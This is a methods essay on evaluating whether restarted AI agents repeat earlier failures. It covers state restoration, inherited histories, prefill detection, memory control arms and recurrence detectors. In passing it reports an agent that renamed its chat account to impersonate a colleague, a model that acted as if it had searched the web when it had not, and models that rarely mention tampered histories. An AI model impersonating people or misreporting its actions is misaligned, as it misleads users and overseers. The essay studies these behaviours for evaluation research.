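Restoring the agent's computer does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. If the tester restored only the agent's computer to its state before the renaming, the chat system would still contain the renamed account. The restarted agent would find an Alex Turner in the directory who was not there the first time, and might therefore behave differently.

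The continuation can also affect outside services. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored with existing save-and-restore methods may repeat actions that have already gone through, including payments. Many services detect a duplicate request by a key attached to it, but a language model writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key. No run in their sample changed an outside service, so their counts don't show how often this happens.

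The best solution is to replace outside services with local copies and reset those copies along with everything else. Where that is impossible, leaving the task out is probably better. Bang and colleagues excluded tasks that needed Google Drive, though they did so because accounts were difficult to configure.

### How many steps the agent gets

An agent with more steps left after the cut has more chances to repeat a mistake. Jericho episodes last 110 steps, so a cut at step 12 leaves 98 steps and a cut at step 90 leaves 20. An agent with a 2% chance of making the mistake at each step would make it at least once in 86% of the longer continuations and 33% of the shorter ones. FAR would therefore be 14% for the early cut and 67% for the late one, even though the agent is the same.

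Measured rates can also fall when agents are allowed more steps. In one test, Bang and colleagues started agents just after a wrong action, without telling them to undo it, and checked whether they ended up back in the state before that action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.0% of cases with a limit of two steps and in 6.4% with a limit of ten. With more steps, the agent probably carried on with its task and moved away from the state that counted as a success.

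The BenchTrace paper does not state how many steps its agents had after the cut. For operational errors, a fixed number of steps after every cut makes cases easier to compare. For strategic errors, the agent needs at least enough steps for the failure to develop, which would be about 70 for the neglected exit. In these cases it is often simplest to give the agent the steps left in the original limit, provided every agent gets the same number on the same case.

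### Checks before accepting a restart

1. Compare every replayed observation with the recording, and decide beforehand which differences to ignore, such as the time on a clock. A loose threshold for matching screenshots is risky. When Bang and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.99 to 0.95, agreement with human judgements on a difficult sample fell from 56.9% to 33.9%.
2. Make the recorded mistake on a spare copy of the restored environment. If GO WEST now leads somewhere, the agent can no longer repeat the failure.
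3. On another spare copy, try the correct action from the failure record. If the game refuses that too, the agent has no fair chance of avoiding the failure.
4. Read the prefix for earlier instances of the same failure mode. If the agent had already ignored a refusal at step 5, the test is whether it does so again within the episode.
5. Search the agent's transcript, notes and files for anything written after the cut. A note from step 14 that the western exit is closed would give the answer away.
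6. Confirm that outside services are back in their earlier state, and that nothing the agent does next can reach a real account.
7. Record the number of steps remaining and confirm that it is the same for every agent on that case.

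## How the inherited history affects the restarted agent

A restarted agent reads the prefix as a record of what it has done so far. That record may contain earlier mistakes, and a different model may have written it, since Huang and colleagues drew BenchTrace's episodes from several models and agent designs. Either of these can change how often the target failure recurs, even if the agent and the environment stay the same.

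An inherited history can make the restarted agent more or less likely to repeat a failure. An agent that inherits three refused commands may continue the pattern and ignore the next refusal, or it may become more careful. An agent that inherits another model's history may continue in that model's manner, or it may return to its own habits and avoid a mistake it would never have made itself. If it returns to its own habits, the failure avoidance rate (FAR) is high even though the agent has learned nothing.

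### Failed turns left in the history

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier failures affect an agent built on Qwen3-8B in AlfWorld, the simulated home. In ordinary runs, the agent completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Harder tasks produce more errors and are less likely to be completed anyway, so these figures do not show that the text itself lowers the completion rate.

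The researchers continued unfinished runs from two points, 25% and 50% of the way through, keeping the environment state and the number of remaining actions the same for each version of the history. In one version, they inserted one to three failed turns, each consisting of an invalid action that left the environment unchanged and the resulting error message. In another, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with matching token counts. In a third, they deleted the most recent failed turns. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the unedited history.

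| Turns edited | Point in the run | Failed turns inserted | Neutral turns inserted | Extra cost of failed turns | Failed turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 | +20.0 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | +13.6 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 | Not tested |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 | Not tested |

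Much of the drop in performance comes from length alone. With three inserted turns, neutral text accounts for about two-thirds of it. Failed turns lower performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text does, and this difference does not clearly grow with the number of turns. Three runs of the 25% condition gave results within a point of one another, but they used the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the effect would vary across other tasks.

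The gains from deletion are harder to interpret because deleting a failed turn also shortens the history. The gains from deleting one failed turn (about 2 points) and two (as many as 20) were also measured on different sets of prefixes, since only prefixes with at least two failed turns can have two deleted. Agents that had failed at least twice may more often have been stuck in a loop that the deletion broke.

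These results concern success rather than repeated mistakes, but Wang, An and colleagues do show one run in which an agent picks up a bowl, tries an unavailable action, and then produces one invalid action after another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this kind of effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model's own earlier errors make further errors more likely. Based on a reading of annotated failures from three benchmarks, the paper reports that roughly 48% of those in AlfWorld resembled self-conditioning, against 33% in a shopping benchmark and 20% in a set of general assistant tasks. It acknowledges that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. Still, earlier failures in a prefix probably lower FAR for at least some agents.

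Deleting the failures from the history will not necessarily help. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) cite another result from Gumaan's study of small models. When those models executed their actions, they repeated a failed call most often if they retried from a history without the failed step. This makes sense, because an agent with no record of a refusal has no reason to avoid the command. In the *Detective* run, deleting the refusal at step 12 would ruin the test, as would cutting the history off before that step.

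### Recovering from a second error of the same type

A finding by Duan and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They collected 613 pairs of errors in which an agent recovered from the first error before making the second in the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the second errors when both errors were of the same type (200 pairs) and 47.5% when the types differed (413 pairs), or 56.8% overall. Duan and colleagues suggest that recovering from one error gives the agent experience it can reuse on the next.

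That may be true, but the same pattern could appear without any learning. Suppose agents make two equally common types of error and recover from 90% of one type and 30% of the other, regardless of earlier errors. Every pair in the data begins with an error the agent recovered from, so three-quarters of the first errors are of the easy type. In same-type pairs, the recovery rate for second errors is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. In different-type pairs, most second errors are of the hard type, and the rate is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%. These hypothetical rates are close to the observed ones, even though history has no effect in the example.

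The experiment in AlfWorld avoids this problem because it compares the same prefix with and without the failed turns. Even if Duan and colleagues are right about learning, both findings can hold, because the inserted turns contained failures without a repair, while the histories in the pairs also contained a repair. A worked repair might help an agent when the error comes back, but the agent might still do worse on the whole task because its history is longer and messier.

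In all 200 same-type pairs, the agent had made an error, recovered, and then made the same type of error again. A test of repeated failures that counts any error of the same type as a recurrence would count all 200 of the later errors, including the 76.0% that the agent went on to repair.

### Continuing another model's work

In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), one model started a software repair and another finished it. The second model always received the edited files. In one condition it also received the first model's full history, and in another just the task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven handoff points.

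| Model that started | Model that finished | With the full history | Without the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.0 | 75.4 |

In each model family, the stronger model did better without the weaker model's history, and the weaker model did better with the stronger model's history. Two agents given the same prefix therefore may not start on equal terms. If Haiku wrote all the prefixes in a benchmark, they might lower Opus's performance and make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. Ganz and colleagues measured success, so the size of any effect on recurrence is unknown.

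A history can also lack information that the model that produced it had. *AgentBaton* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reveal its full reasoning, which may limit what the next model inherits. This matters most for strategic errors, because if a bad plan appeared only in the hidden reasoning, the restarted agent receives the actions without the plan and may well make a better plan.

### Whether a model can tell that a history is not its own

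Prefilling means inserting text into a conversation as if the model had written it. A tester does this whenever they give an agent another model's prefix as its own past turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice prefilled text.

The experiment started with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, it kept the questions on which the model gave the same answer to seven wordings. The experiment then inserted text in favour of the other option, as the model's reasoning, as the opening of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. The model counted as detecting the insertion if it said, when asked afterwards, that some of the text was not its own. It counted as resisting the insertion if its final answer differed from the inserted position.

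Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted replies. It never disowned text it had written. Opus often went back to its own preference without detecting the insertion, or detected the insertion but went along with it. With inserted replies, which most resemble an agent's prefix, the first happened in 28% of cases and the second in 4%.

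Style influenced detection most, while resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference. When the writer of the inserted text could imitate five of Opus's own responses, the three detection rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%.

The researchers also showed models complete coding runs and asked whether they had written them. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% with one wording of the question and 53.7% with another that did not mention inserted text, where chance is 50%. Some cues the models used had little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 claimed successful runs more readily than failed ones, whoever had written them. In some transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to the messages, and Opus cited these as evidence. Removing the tags changed how often Opus claimed to have written chat logs by 24 percentage points.

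If an agent recognises a prefix as foreign, it may stop trusting the prefix, check its surroundings again or drop the plan. Any of these could prevent the target failure and raise FAR for a reason unrelated to the lesson under test. The agent probably won't mention that it noticed. When 14 models simply continued chat conversations, some of which contained a replaced turn, each mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. How often agents silently change course is unknown, because a preference between two kinds of game is much simpler than a plan in a long task.

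A tester can reduce the problem by inspecting the raw messages the model receives, since a transcript viewer may not show hidden tags. The tester can also ask the agent whether it wrote the earlier turns, and ask the same about histories it did write. These questions should come after the continuation ends, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that warning models beforehand increased both detection and resistance.

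Another option is to present the history as a log of another agent's work instead of the restarted agent's own. This is one of the two transfer methods in *AgentBaton*. The test then measures whether the agent repeats another agent's mistake, which is a slightly different question.

### When the test setting differs from real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a way to separate the effect of a history written with another model from the effect of an unrealistic setting. They took real conversations with an older model, cut them off before a reply and had a newer model write the reply. They used the results to predict how often the newer model would show 20 kinds of misbehavior after release.

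For GPT-5.4, they compared three rates of misbehaviour:

- GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations in the test setting
- GPT-5.4 continuing its own conversations in the test setting
- GPT-5.4 in real use

The gap between the first two rates comes from the change of history, and the gap between the last two comes from the setting. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from the setting. With a perfectly realistic setting, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies in the test and the software in real use.

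The inherited history may have a larger effect in tests of repeated failures than in the tests with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Those two models are closely related, and each test covered only one reply, whereas a restarted agent may continue a very different model's work for dozens of steps.

Testers can make the same three-way comparison for a repeated failure. Suppose an agent ignores refusals 10% of the time in real use, 5% of the time in the test setting with its own prefixes, and 15% of the time in the test setting with another model's prefixes. The setting halves the rate, and the other model's prefixes triple it. A tester who compared only the 10% and 15% figures would see a 1.5-fold error and might conclude that the test was fairly realistic.

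Tool responses are especially hard to reproduce because they depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate these responses for coding agents. A judge, also built on GPT-5.4, then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

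The original run is less useful to the simulator when the new agent takes a different path, as it does when it avoids its old mistake. If the agent in *Detective* tried an exit not taken in the recorded run, a simulator without access to the game would have to invent the room behind it. Simulated tools are therefore least reliable in the continuations that count towards FAR, so a restored copy of the real environment is better where one is available.

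### Own, shared or cleaned prefixes

A tester can take each agent's prefixes from its own failed runs, give every agent the same prefixes, or remove earlier failures from the prefixes.

| Prefix | What it controls | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Own | The history matches the agent's style, reasoning and habits | Agents face different situations, and an agent that seldom fails supplies few cases |
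| Shared | Every agent faces the same situation after the same earlier mistakes | The history may suit some agents better than others, and some may recognise it as foreign |
| Cleaned | Earlier mistakes no longer influence the agent | The agent loses information, and the history may no longer match the environment |

An agent's own prefixes are best for estimating how often it repeats its mistakes in use. They are a poor basis for comparing agents, partly because some agents' histories contain far fewer failed turns than others'. Wang, An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in AlfWorld with a reward for success alone, and failed turns made up 8.7% of its history on average. When they also rewarded valid actions, the share fell to 2.8%. If each version continued from its own prefixes, a difference in FAR could come from the model's decisions after the restart or from the share of failed turns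 before it.

Shared prefixes are better for comparing agents, provided no agent has the advantage of continuing its own work. Pakhomov and colleagues used histories from two models and tested two other models on them. If the prefixes come from several models, a tester can also report FAR separately for each source model and see whether the ranking of the agents changes.

Cleaned prefixes can help show whether earlier failures in the text cause later ones, but careless cleaning can do more harm than leaving the failures in. Pakhomov and colleagues restored 319 tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of the history. The models filled in 50.1% of the next few entries correctly with the unedited history, but only 43.7% when the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value, although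 the grid was the same. Most of the drop came from entries other than the falsified one, and the researchers have no explanation for that part. Keeping the mistake and adding a note with the correct value raised accuracy to 65.8%, but a test of repeated failures can't use such a note because it gives away the answer.

Editing the history can even cause the agent to repeat an action. In a second experiment, on simulated everyday apps, the researchers replaced the confirmation of a successful database write with a message that it had failed. In tasks where the write had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51.25% of continuations, compared with 3.75% when the confirmation was left unchanged. A recurrence detector that checked only actions might count these duplicates as the agent's failures, even though the tester's edit caused them.

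A tester should therefore delete only turns that left the environment unchanged, and never rewrite a failure as a success. Even a refused command may have changed the environment, for example by using up a move in a game with a turn limit. The tester also has to keep the refusal or other evidence that makes the target failure a mistake. Because deletion shortens the history, the tester needs a second version that replaces the deleted turns with neutral ones of the same length. If FAR rises equally in both versions, the failed turns were lowering it, but if it rises only in the shorter version, the cause was the length of the history.

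## Showing the agent its past failure and choosing a comparison

A restarted agent may have memories of earlier episodes in addition to the prefix. To measure what it learned from one past failure, a tester has to control which episodes those memories come from and know how often the agent would avoid the failure with no memory.

### A signal episode followed by noise

In each BenchTrace test, Huang and colleagues show the agent the signal episode, then any noise episodes, and then have it continue the cut test episode. The noise episodes contain only failures of other modes, so an agent that learned to avoid the target failure should have learned this from the signal episode.

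For the repeated GO WEST in *Detective*, the noise episodes might show agents taking long routes or overlooking exits. This separation depends on accurate labels. If the annotators missed a repeated command in a noise episode, the agent sees an extra example of that failure. This probably happens sometimes on Jericho, where annotators often disagreed about failure modes.

Distance is the number of recorded episodes the agent receives, including the signal episode. At distance 1 the agent gets only the signal episode, and at distance 10 it also gets nine noise episodes. On Jericho, those nine episodes add about 860 steps between the signal episode and the test.

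A longer distance makes the lesson older and also adds material to the agent's memory. To separate these effects, a tester could keep the number of episodes at ten and move the signal episode from first to last. If the failure avoidance rate (FAR) rises, the age of the lesson mattered. If it doesn't, the amount of other material is more likely the problem.

Proximity is how closely the signal episode is related to the test episode. BenchTrace has three degrees of proximity. On Jericho, a subtask is a single game.

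| Proximity | Signal episode | A lesson that would help in *Detective* | Test cases, all environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same episode | The recording that the test continues | This room has no western exit | 1,095 |
| Same subtask | Another recording of the same game | The same note if the agent got stuck in the same room, otherwise a general rule | 1,044 |
| Different subtask | A recording of another game | After a refusal, try something else | 1,425 |

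When the agent is tested on the same episode, it has already seen how the run it is about to continue turned out, so remembering one fact may be enough. A test on a different game requires a lesson that doesn't depend on the map. Huang and colleagues contrast two sets of notes on *Detective*. One lists rooms, directions and ways to die, while the other gives advice that could help in any game, such as reading documents and not repeating unproductive actions.

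### How often an agent with no memory avoids the failure

ReAct has no memory of earlier episodes, so the signal episode cannot affect it. Its FAR of 30.1% on Jericho with Qwen3-32B is therefore the baseline for the other frameworks. Some of that 30.1% is chance, since a model that made a mistake once may choose differently the next time, and some may come from continuing the work of models with different tendencies.

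ReMem's FAR of 43.1% is therefore a gain of 13.0 percentage points over ReAct, which means it repeated the failure in about a fifth fewer cases. RAG's 29.0% is no improvement on ReAct. The table gives ReAct's FAR in each environment and how far each framework with a memory differs from it. All the results are with Qwen3-32B.

| Framework | Jericho | AlfWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | Web shopping | Travel planning |
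|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (FAR, %) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| RAG | −1.1 | −1.4 | +16.5 | +6.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| ReMem | +13.0 | +12.0 | −9.4 | +5.0 | +0.4 | +5.9 |
| MemRL | +1.7 | +13.1 | +7.5 | +9.0 | +3.4 | −1.3 |
| Reflexion | +1.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +6.7 | −4.1 | +2.3 |
| EvoTest | +8.0 | +5.9 | +3.6 | +13.3 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
| AutoSkill | +0.7 | +1.7 | +6.0 | −0.2 | −4.0 | +2.3 |

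FAR is hard to interpret without the baseline because the baseline varies so much. AutoSkill's 51.0% on ScienceWorld is slightly below what ReAct achieves there with no memory, even though it is higher than ReMem's 43.1% on Jericho. Of the 36 differences from ReAct, 29 are positive, and only EvoTest improved on ReAct in every comparison. Many of the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues conclude that learning from past episodes generally raises FAR. Their results for Qwen3-32B fit that conclusion, but their results for GPT-4.1 do not. They ran GPT-4.1 only on Jericho and AlfWorld, where FAR was lower with learning in eight of the twelve comparisons.

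| Framework, with GPT-4.1 | Jericho | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (FAR, %) | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| RAG | −9.1 | −3.7 |
| ReMem | −0.6 | +10.7 |
| MemRL | −1.7 | +17.3 |
| Reflexion | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| EvoTest | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| AutoSkill | +0.9 | −1.7 |

ReMem's 13-point gain on Jericho disappeared when the model changed, although its gain on AlfWorld remained. All six frameworks scored higher than ReAct on Jericho with GPT-4.1, by 0.3 to 5.5 points. Their memories may have helped them play a little better without making them less likely to repeat the target failure.

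Even a clear gain over ReAct may not come from memory, because the frameworks differ in other ways. ReMem adds a reasoning step and EvoTest rewrites the prompt, and either change might prevent mistakes by itself. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) therefore tests each agent twice, once as normal and once without access to what it has stored. If ReMem still avoided 43% of failures with an empty memory, the signal episode could not be the reason.

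*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared retries that differed only in the agent's memory of its failed attempt. In one of the puzzles, the player moves screws to free wooden boards. A screw that frees nothing takes up one of a few empty holes, and the level is lost once no hole is left. After a failure, the researchers restarted three GPT-5.6 models from the same fresh board, 18 times in each condition. The agents reached the same dead end in 12 retries with their memory cleared, 16 with the full history of the failed attempt, and 15 with a summary they had written of it.

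Zhang and colleagues decline to rank these conditions, because 8 of the 15 retries they reran ended differently. The cleared condition is still informative, because six of its retries escaped the old dead end with no memory. A tester who had run only the full-history condition, where two retries escaped, might have credited memory for those two.

### Whether agents forget over distance

Huang and colleagues report that agents forget early lessons as noise episodes accumulate. Their evidence is that FAR is lower at distance 10 than at distance 1 for most frameworks on Jericho with Qwen3-32B, when the signal and test episodes are the same.

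| Framework | FAR at distance 1 (%) | Distance 5 | Distance 10 | Change from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.3 | 32.1 | 8.3 | −15.0 |
| RAG | 30.8 | 22.2 | 9.1 | −21.7 |
| ReMem | 37.0 | 35.7 | 36.4 | −0.6 |
| MemRL | 32.1 | 22.2 | 25.0 | −7.1 |
| Reflexion | 26.7 | 37.5 | 16.7 | −10.0 |
| EvoTest | 48.1 | 40.9 | 16.7 | −31.4 |
| AutoSkill | 25.9 | 37.0 | 27.3 | +1.4 |

ReAct stores no lessons, so forgetting cannot explain why its FAR fell by 15.0 points. The average FAR of the six frameworks with a memory fell by 11.6 points, so their lead over ReAct grew from 10.1 points to 13.6. Only RAG and EvoTest had larger drops than ReAct.

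The cases at distance 10 may have been harder, or the drop may be chance. All seven figures at that distance are multiples of 1/11 or 1/12, which suggests that each comes from about a dozen cases. ReAct's 8.3% would then be one success in twelve cases, and one more success would have doubled it.

These results therefore don't show that agents in general forget over distance. EvoTest's fall from 48.1% to 16.7% is the best candidate for real forgetting, and Huang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that simple retrieval has trouble finding the relevant lesson among so many other episodes. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on agent memory, provides some support for this. It reports that task success with existing memory methods improved at first and then fell below the no-memory baseline as their memories grew.

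A better test would use the same cut episodes at every distance and change only the number of noise episodes. ReAct's FAR should then vary only by chance, and the size of that variation would indicate how much chance affects the results.

Lin and colleagues use this kind of design with simulated trading tasks. An agent learns from two episodes of one kind of task and takes a test, then learns from three unrelated episodes and takes the same test again. They average the drops in score, counting improvements as zero, and subtract the average drop of a baseline that learns nothing. The subtraction matters because scores vary from run to run, so even the baseline shows some drops. Eight of the nine methods had a smaller average drop than the baseline.

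The results for proximity are just as uneven. At distance 1, the six frameworks' average FAR was 33.4% with the same episode, 39.8% with another episode of the same game and 34.7% with a different game. ReAct's FAR was 23.3%, 44.4% and 26.7% in the same three conditions, although the signal episode made no difference to ReAct. The frameworks' advantage disappeared with another episode of the same game and returned with a different game, the hardest condition, which is hard to explain as an effect of proximity.

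Scores give a clearer sign of harm. When the signal episode came from a different game, all six frameworks scored below ReAct's 23.9% at distance 1. AutoSkill had the highest FAR in that condition (46.2%) and the lowest score (17.6%). Huang and colleagues think the agents applied lessons from one game too rigidly in another.

### Correct diagnosis and avoidance

An agent can only learn from a signal episode if it works out what went wrong there. For operational failures, FAR was higher when the model diagnosed the signal episode fully correctly (48.5% against 37.3%), but detecting the failure and locating the right steps was not enough. FAR was 34.6% when the model did both, whether or not it also diagnosed the failure correctly, and 39.6% otherwise.

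Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows where a failure happened, but not why, has nothing to act on and may be misled. This may be true, but the figures show only an association. The study did not assign correct diagnoses to some cases and wrong ones to others, and obvious mistakes may be easy both to diagnose and to avoid.

Pooling the environments can also produce a gap like the one for location. Qwen3-32B located failures relatively well in AlfWorld, where ReAct has its lowest FAR (15.4%), and less well in ScienceWorld, where ReAct's FAR is 51.2%. The group with correct locations may therefore contain more cases from environments where every agent does badly. Locating the failure could help a little in each environment and still be associated with a lower FAR overall.

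BenchTrace's questions about an episode are also separate from the agent's own learning. A model may diagnose a failure correctly when asked about it, even if the agent's framework stores a different lesson or fails to retrieve the right one.

An easy check is to compute ReAct's FAR for the same groups of cases. ReAct never uses the signal episode, so if it also does better on the correctly diagnosed cases, at least part of the gap comes from the cases themselves.

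The summaries in the screw puzzle are examples of poor diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 24 of them after failed attempts. It blamed missed clicks or missing observations in all 24 and never recognised that the empty holes had run out. In 15, it said to continue with the failed plan on the next attempt. However, many of the histories it was summarising ended before the final dead end appeared on the screen.

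### How a stored lesson can reproduce an error

A wrong lesson can do more damage than no lesson. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports on an AlfWorld agent whose task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. The agent wrote a reflection after each failure, and all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, but the follow-up experiment is useful. The researchers took 16 tasks on which the agent kept writing near-identical reflections and reran them, wiping its memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, after previously needing seven and eight attempts. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. The stored reflections had been holding the agent back on two tasks, and the rest were too hard for it with or without them.

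In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe how an error might persist after the lesson that contained it is deleted. Suppose an agent playing *Detective* concludes that a refused command sometimes works the second time. It stores this as a rule and repeats refused commands in later games, some of which go well for other reasons. When the agent looks through its successful games for lessons, it finds the repeated commands and may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule would not prevent this, because the transcripts it influenced remain. Wang and colleagues call this cycle error reproduction.

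Their own method keeps the transcripts but discards each lesson after one task. With Llama-4-Scout in AlfWorld, it succeeded on 54.7% of new tasks. A version that stored its lessons succeeded on 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% for ReAct with no memory. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was much smaller, with 96.0% success when lessons were discarded and 92.7% when they were stored. Storing lessons hurt performance in all four settings they tested, but these results don't show whether the agent was reproducing past errors or, more simply, reading the same bad lesson repeatedly.

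To look for the cycle itself, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that did not. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they drew on runs that had used a flagged lesson. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, and may do the same with lessons derived from those runs. All of these lessons would then look harmful even if none contained an error.

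A lesson can also be wrong because the failure it came from was bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), models chose between two tools and had a log of how reliable each had been over hundreds of runs. The better tool had just failed by chance. The models picked the worse tool 0.4% of the time when their memory held an irrelevant note, and 11.6% of the time when it held a lesson the same model had written about the chance failure.

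Every model in that comparison received the same log and the same information about the failure, so the lesson itself caused the difference. The effect was also smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Six of the eleven models were clearly susceptible, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect was below 10 points. If a signal episode contains a sensible action that happened to fail, an agent may wrongly learn to avoid that action.

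### Control arms

A control arm is a version of the test that leaves out or replaces one component. A tester should run at least three control arms in addition to the main test, using the same cut episodes in all of them.

| Arm | What the agent receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing from earlier episodes, with the framework otherwise unchanged | How often the agent avoids the failure anyway |
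| Irrelevant memory | Noise episodes only, with an extra one in place of the signal episode | The effect of extra text and general practice |
| Main test | The signal episode and the noise episodes | The effect of having seen the failure |
| Correct lesson | An accurate written lesson about the failure | Whether the agent can use the right lesson when it has it |

Suppose FAR is 30% with no memory, 35% with irrelevant memory, 43% in the main test and 65% with a correct lesson. Of the main test's 13-point gain over no memory, 5 points come from material unrelated to the failure and 8 from the signal episode. Giving the agent the correct lesson adds another 22 points, which suggests that it often draws the wrong lesson from the episode or fails to retrieve the right one. In the remaining 35% of cases, the agent repeats the failure even when given the correct lesson.

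Agents often fail even when they are given the correct memory. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) collects results from benchmarks that test this, and on one of them the best agent reached only 52.7%.

The wording of the correct lesson also matters. "This room has no western exit" almost specifies the next move, whereas "after a refusal, try a different command" requires the agent to recognise when it applies. The tester should choose one kind of lesson in advance and publish it with the results.

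A fourth arm can supply a lesson that is plausible but wrong. Wang and colleagues did this with 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. With incorrect skills, it completed about one task fewer than with none, so the experiment is much better evidence that correct skills help than that incorrect ones hurt.

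When an agent has accumulated many lessons, testing them one at a time takes many runs. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead randomly include or leave out groups of related lessons on practice tasks and compare success with and without each group. Agents whose lessons were curated using these measurements averaged 66.9% success, compared with 55.5% for agents with all their lessons, 54.1% for agents with none, and 53.8% for agents that chose which lessons to keep.

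Averages can also hide harm, because a memory may prevent some repeats and cause others. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests for harm directly on 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. Reviewers read the failed runs of five memory systems on these tasks and found 115 in which memory had visibly influenced the decision that led to failure, for example by leading the agent to apply an old fix to the wrong component.

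A tester measuring repeated failures can similarly run the agent several times without a memory and note the cases where it always avoids the failure. If the agent fails in those cases when given a memory, the memory is probably the cause. The overall gain doesn't show how often this happens, since a 13-point gain could mean that memory prevented the failure in 13% of cases and caused it in none, or that it prevented it in 33% and caused it in 20%.

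## Deciding whether the failure happened again

After the restarted agent finishes, the tester has to decide whether the continuation contains the target failure. Reading thousands of continuations of up to a hundred steps each is rarely practical, so testers need a recurrence detector.

Huang and colleagues use two rules in BenchTrace. Both compare the observations that the environment returned and ignore the agent's actions.

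- **System and operational errors.** The failure recurs if any step of the continuation returns the same observation as any step in the target's range.
- **Strategic errors.** The tester slides a window along the continuation, as long as the target's step range. For each position, recall is the share of the target's observations that also appear in the window. The failure recurs if recall reaches 0.5 in any window.

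The rules take little compute, and the same code works in all six environments because it needs no knowledge of the task. However, one can easily construct cases in which the rules give the wrong answer. The next two subsections give examples inferred from the published definitions, but the paper does not report how often such cases occur.

### Operational errors: matching one observation

In the *Detective* run, the target is the GO WEST command at step 13, and its observation is "You can't go that way". If the restarted agent types GO WEST at step 13, the game prints the same sentence and the rule correctly counts this as a recurrence.

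Suppose instead that the agent goes east, explores for thirty steps and tries a blocked exit in another room. Trying it once is reasonable, but the game prints the same sentence, so the rule again counts a recurrence. With 98 steps left, an agent that explores will probably see that sentence somewhere, so for this target FAR would mostly measure whether the agent ever tries a blocked exit.

The rule can count an error of omission as repeated even when the agent avoids it. Suppose the target is a perception error in which the agent entered a room but never read the note there. The marked step is the one that enters the room, so its observation is the room's description. If the prefix ends outside the room, an agent that walks in and reads the note still sees that description, so the rule counts a recurrence.

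Keeping the marked step and restarting the agent inside the room does not solve this. If the agent reads the note and later walks back through the room, it may see the description again, which the rule counts as a recurrence. If the agent leaves without reading the note and never returns, it has repeated the failure, but the rule counts this as avoidance.

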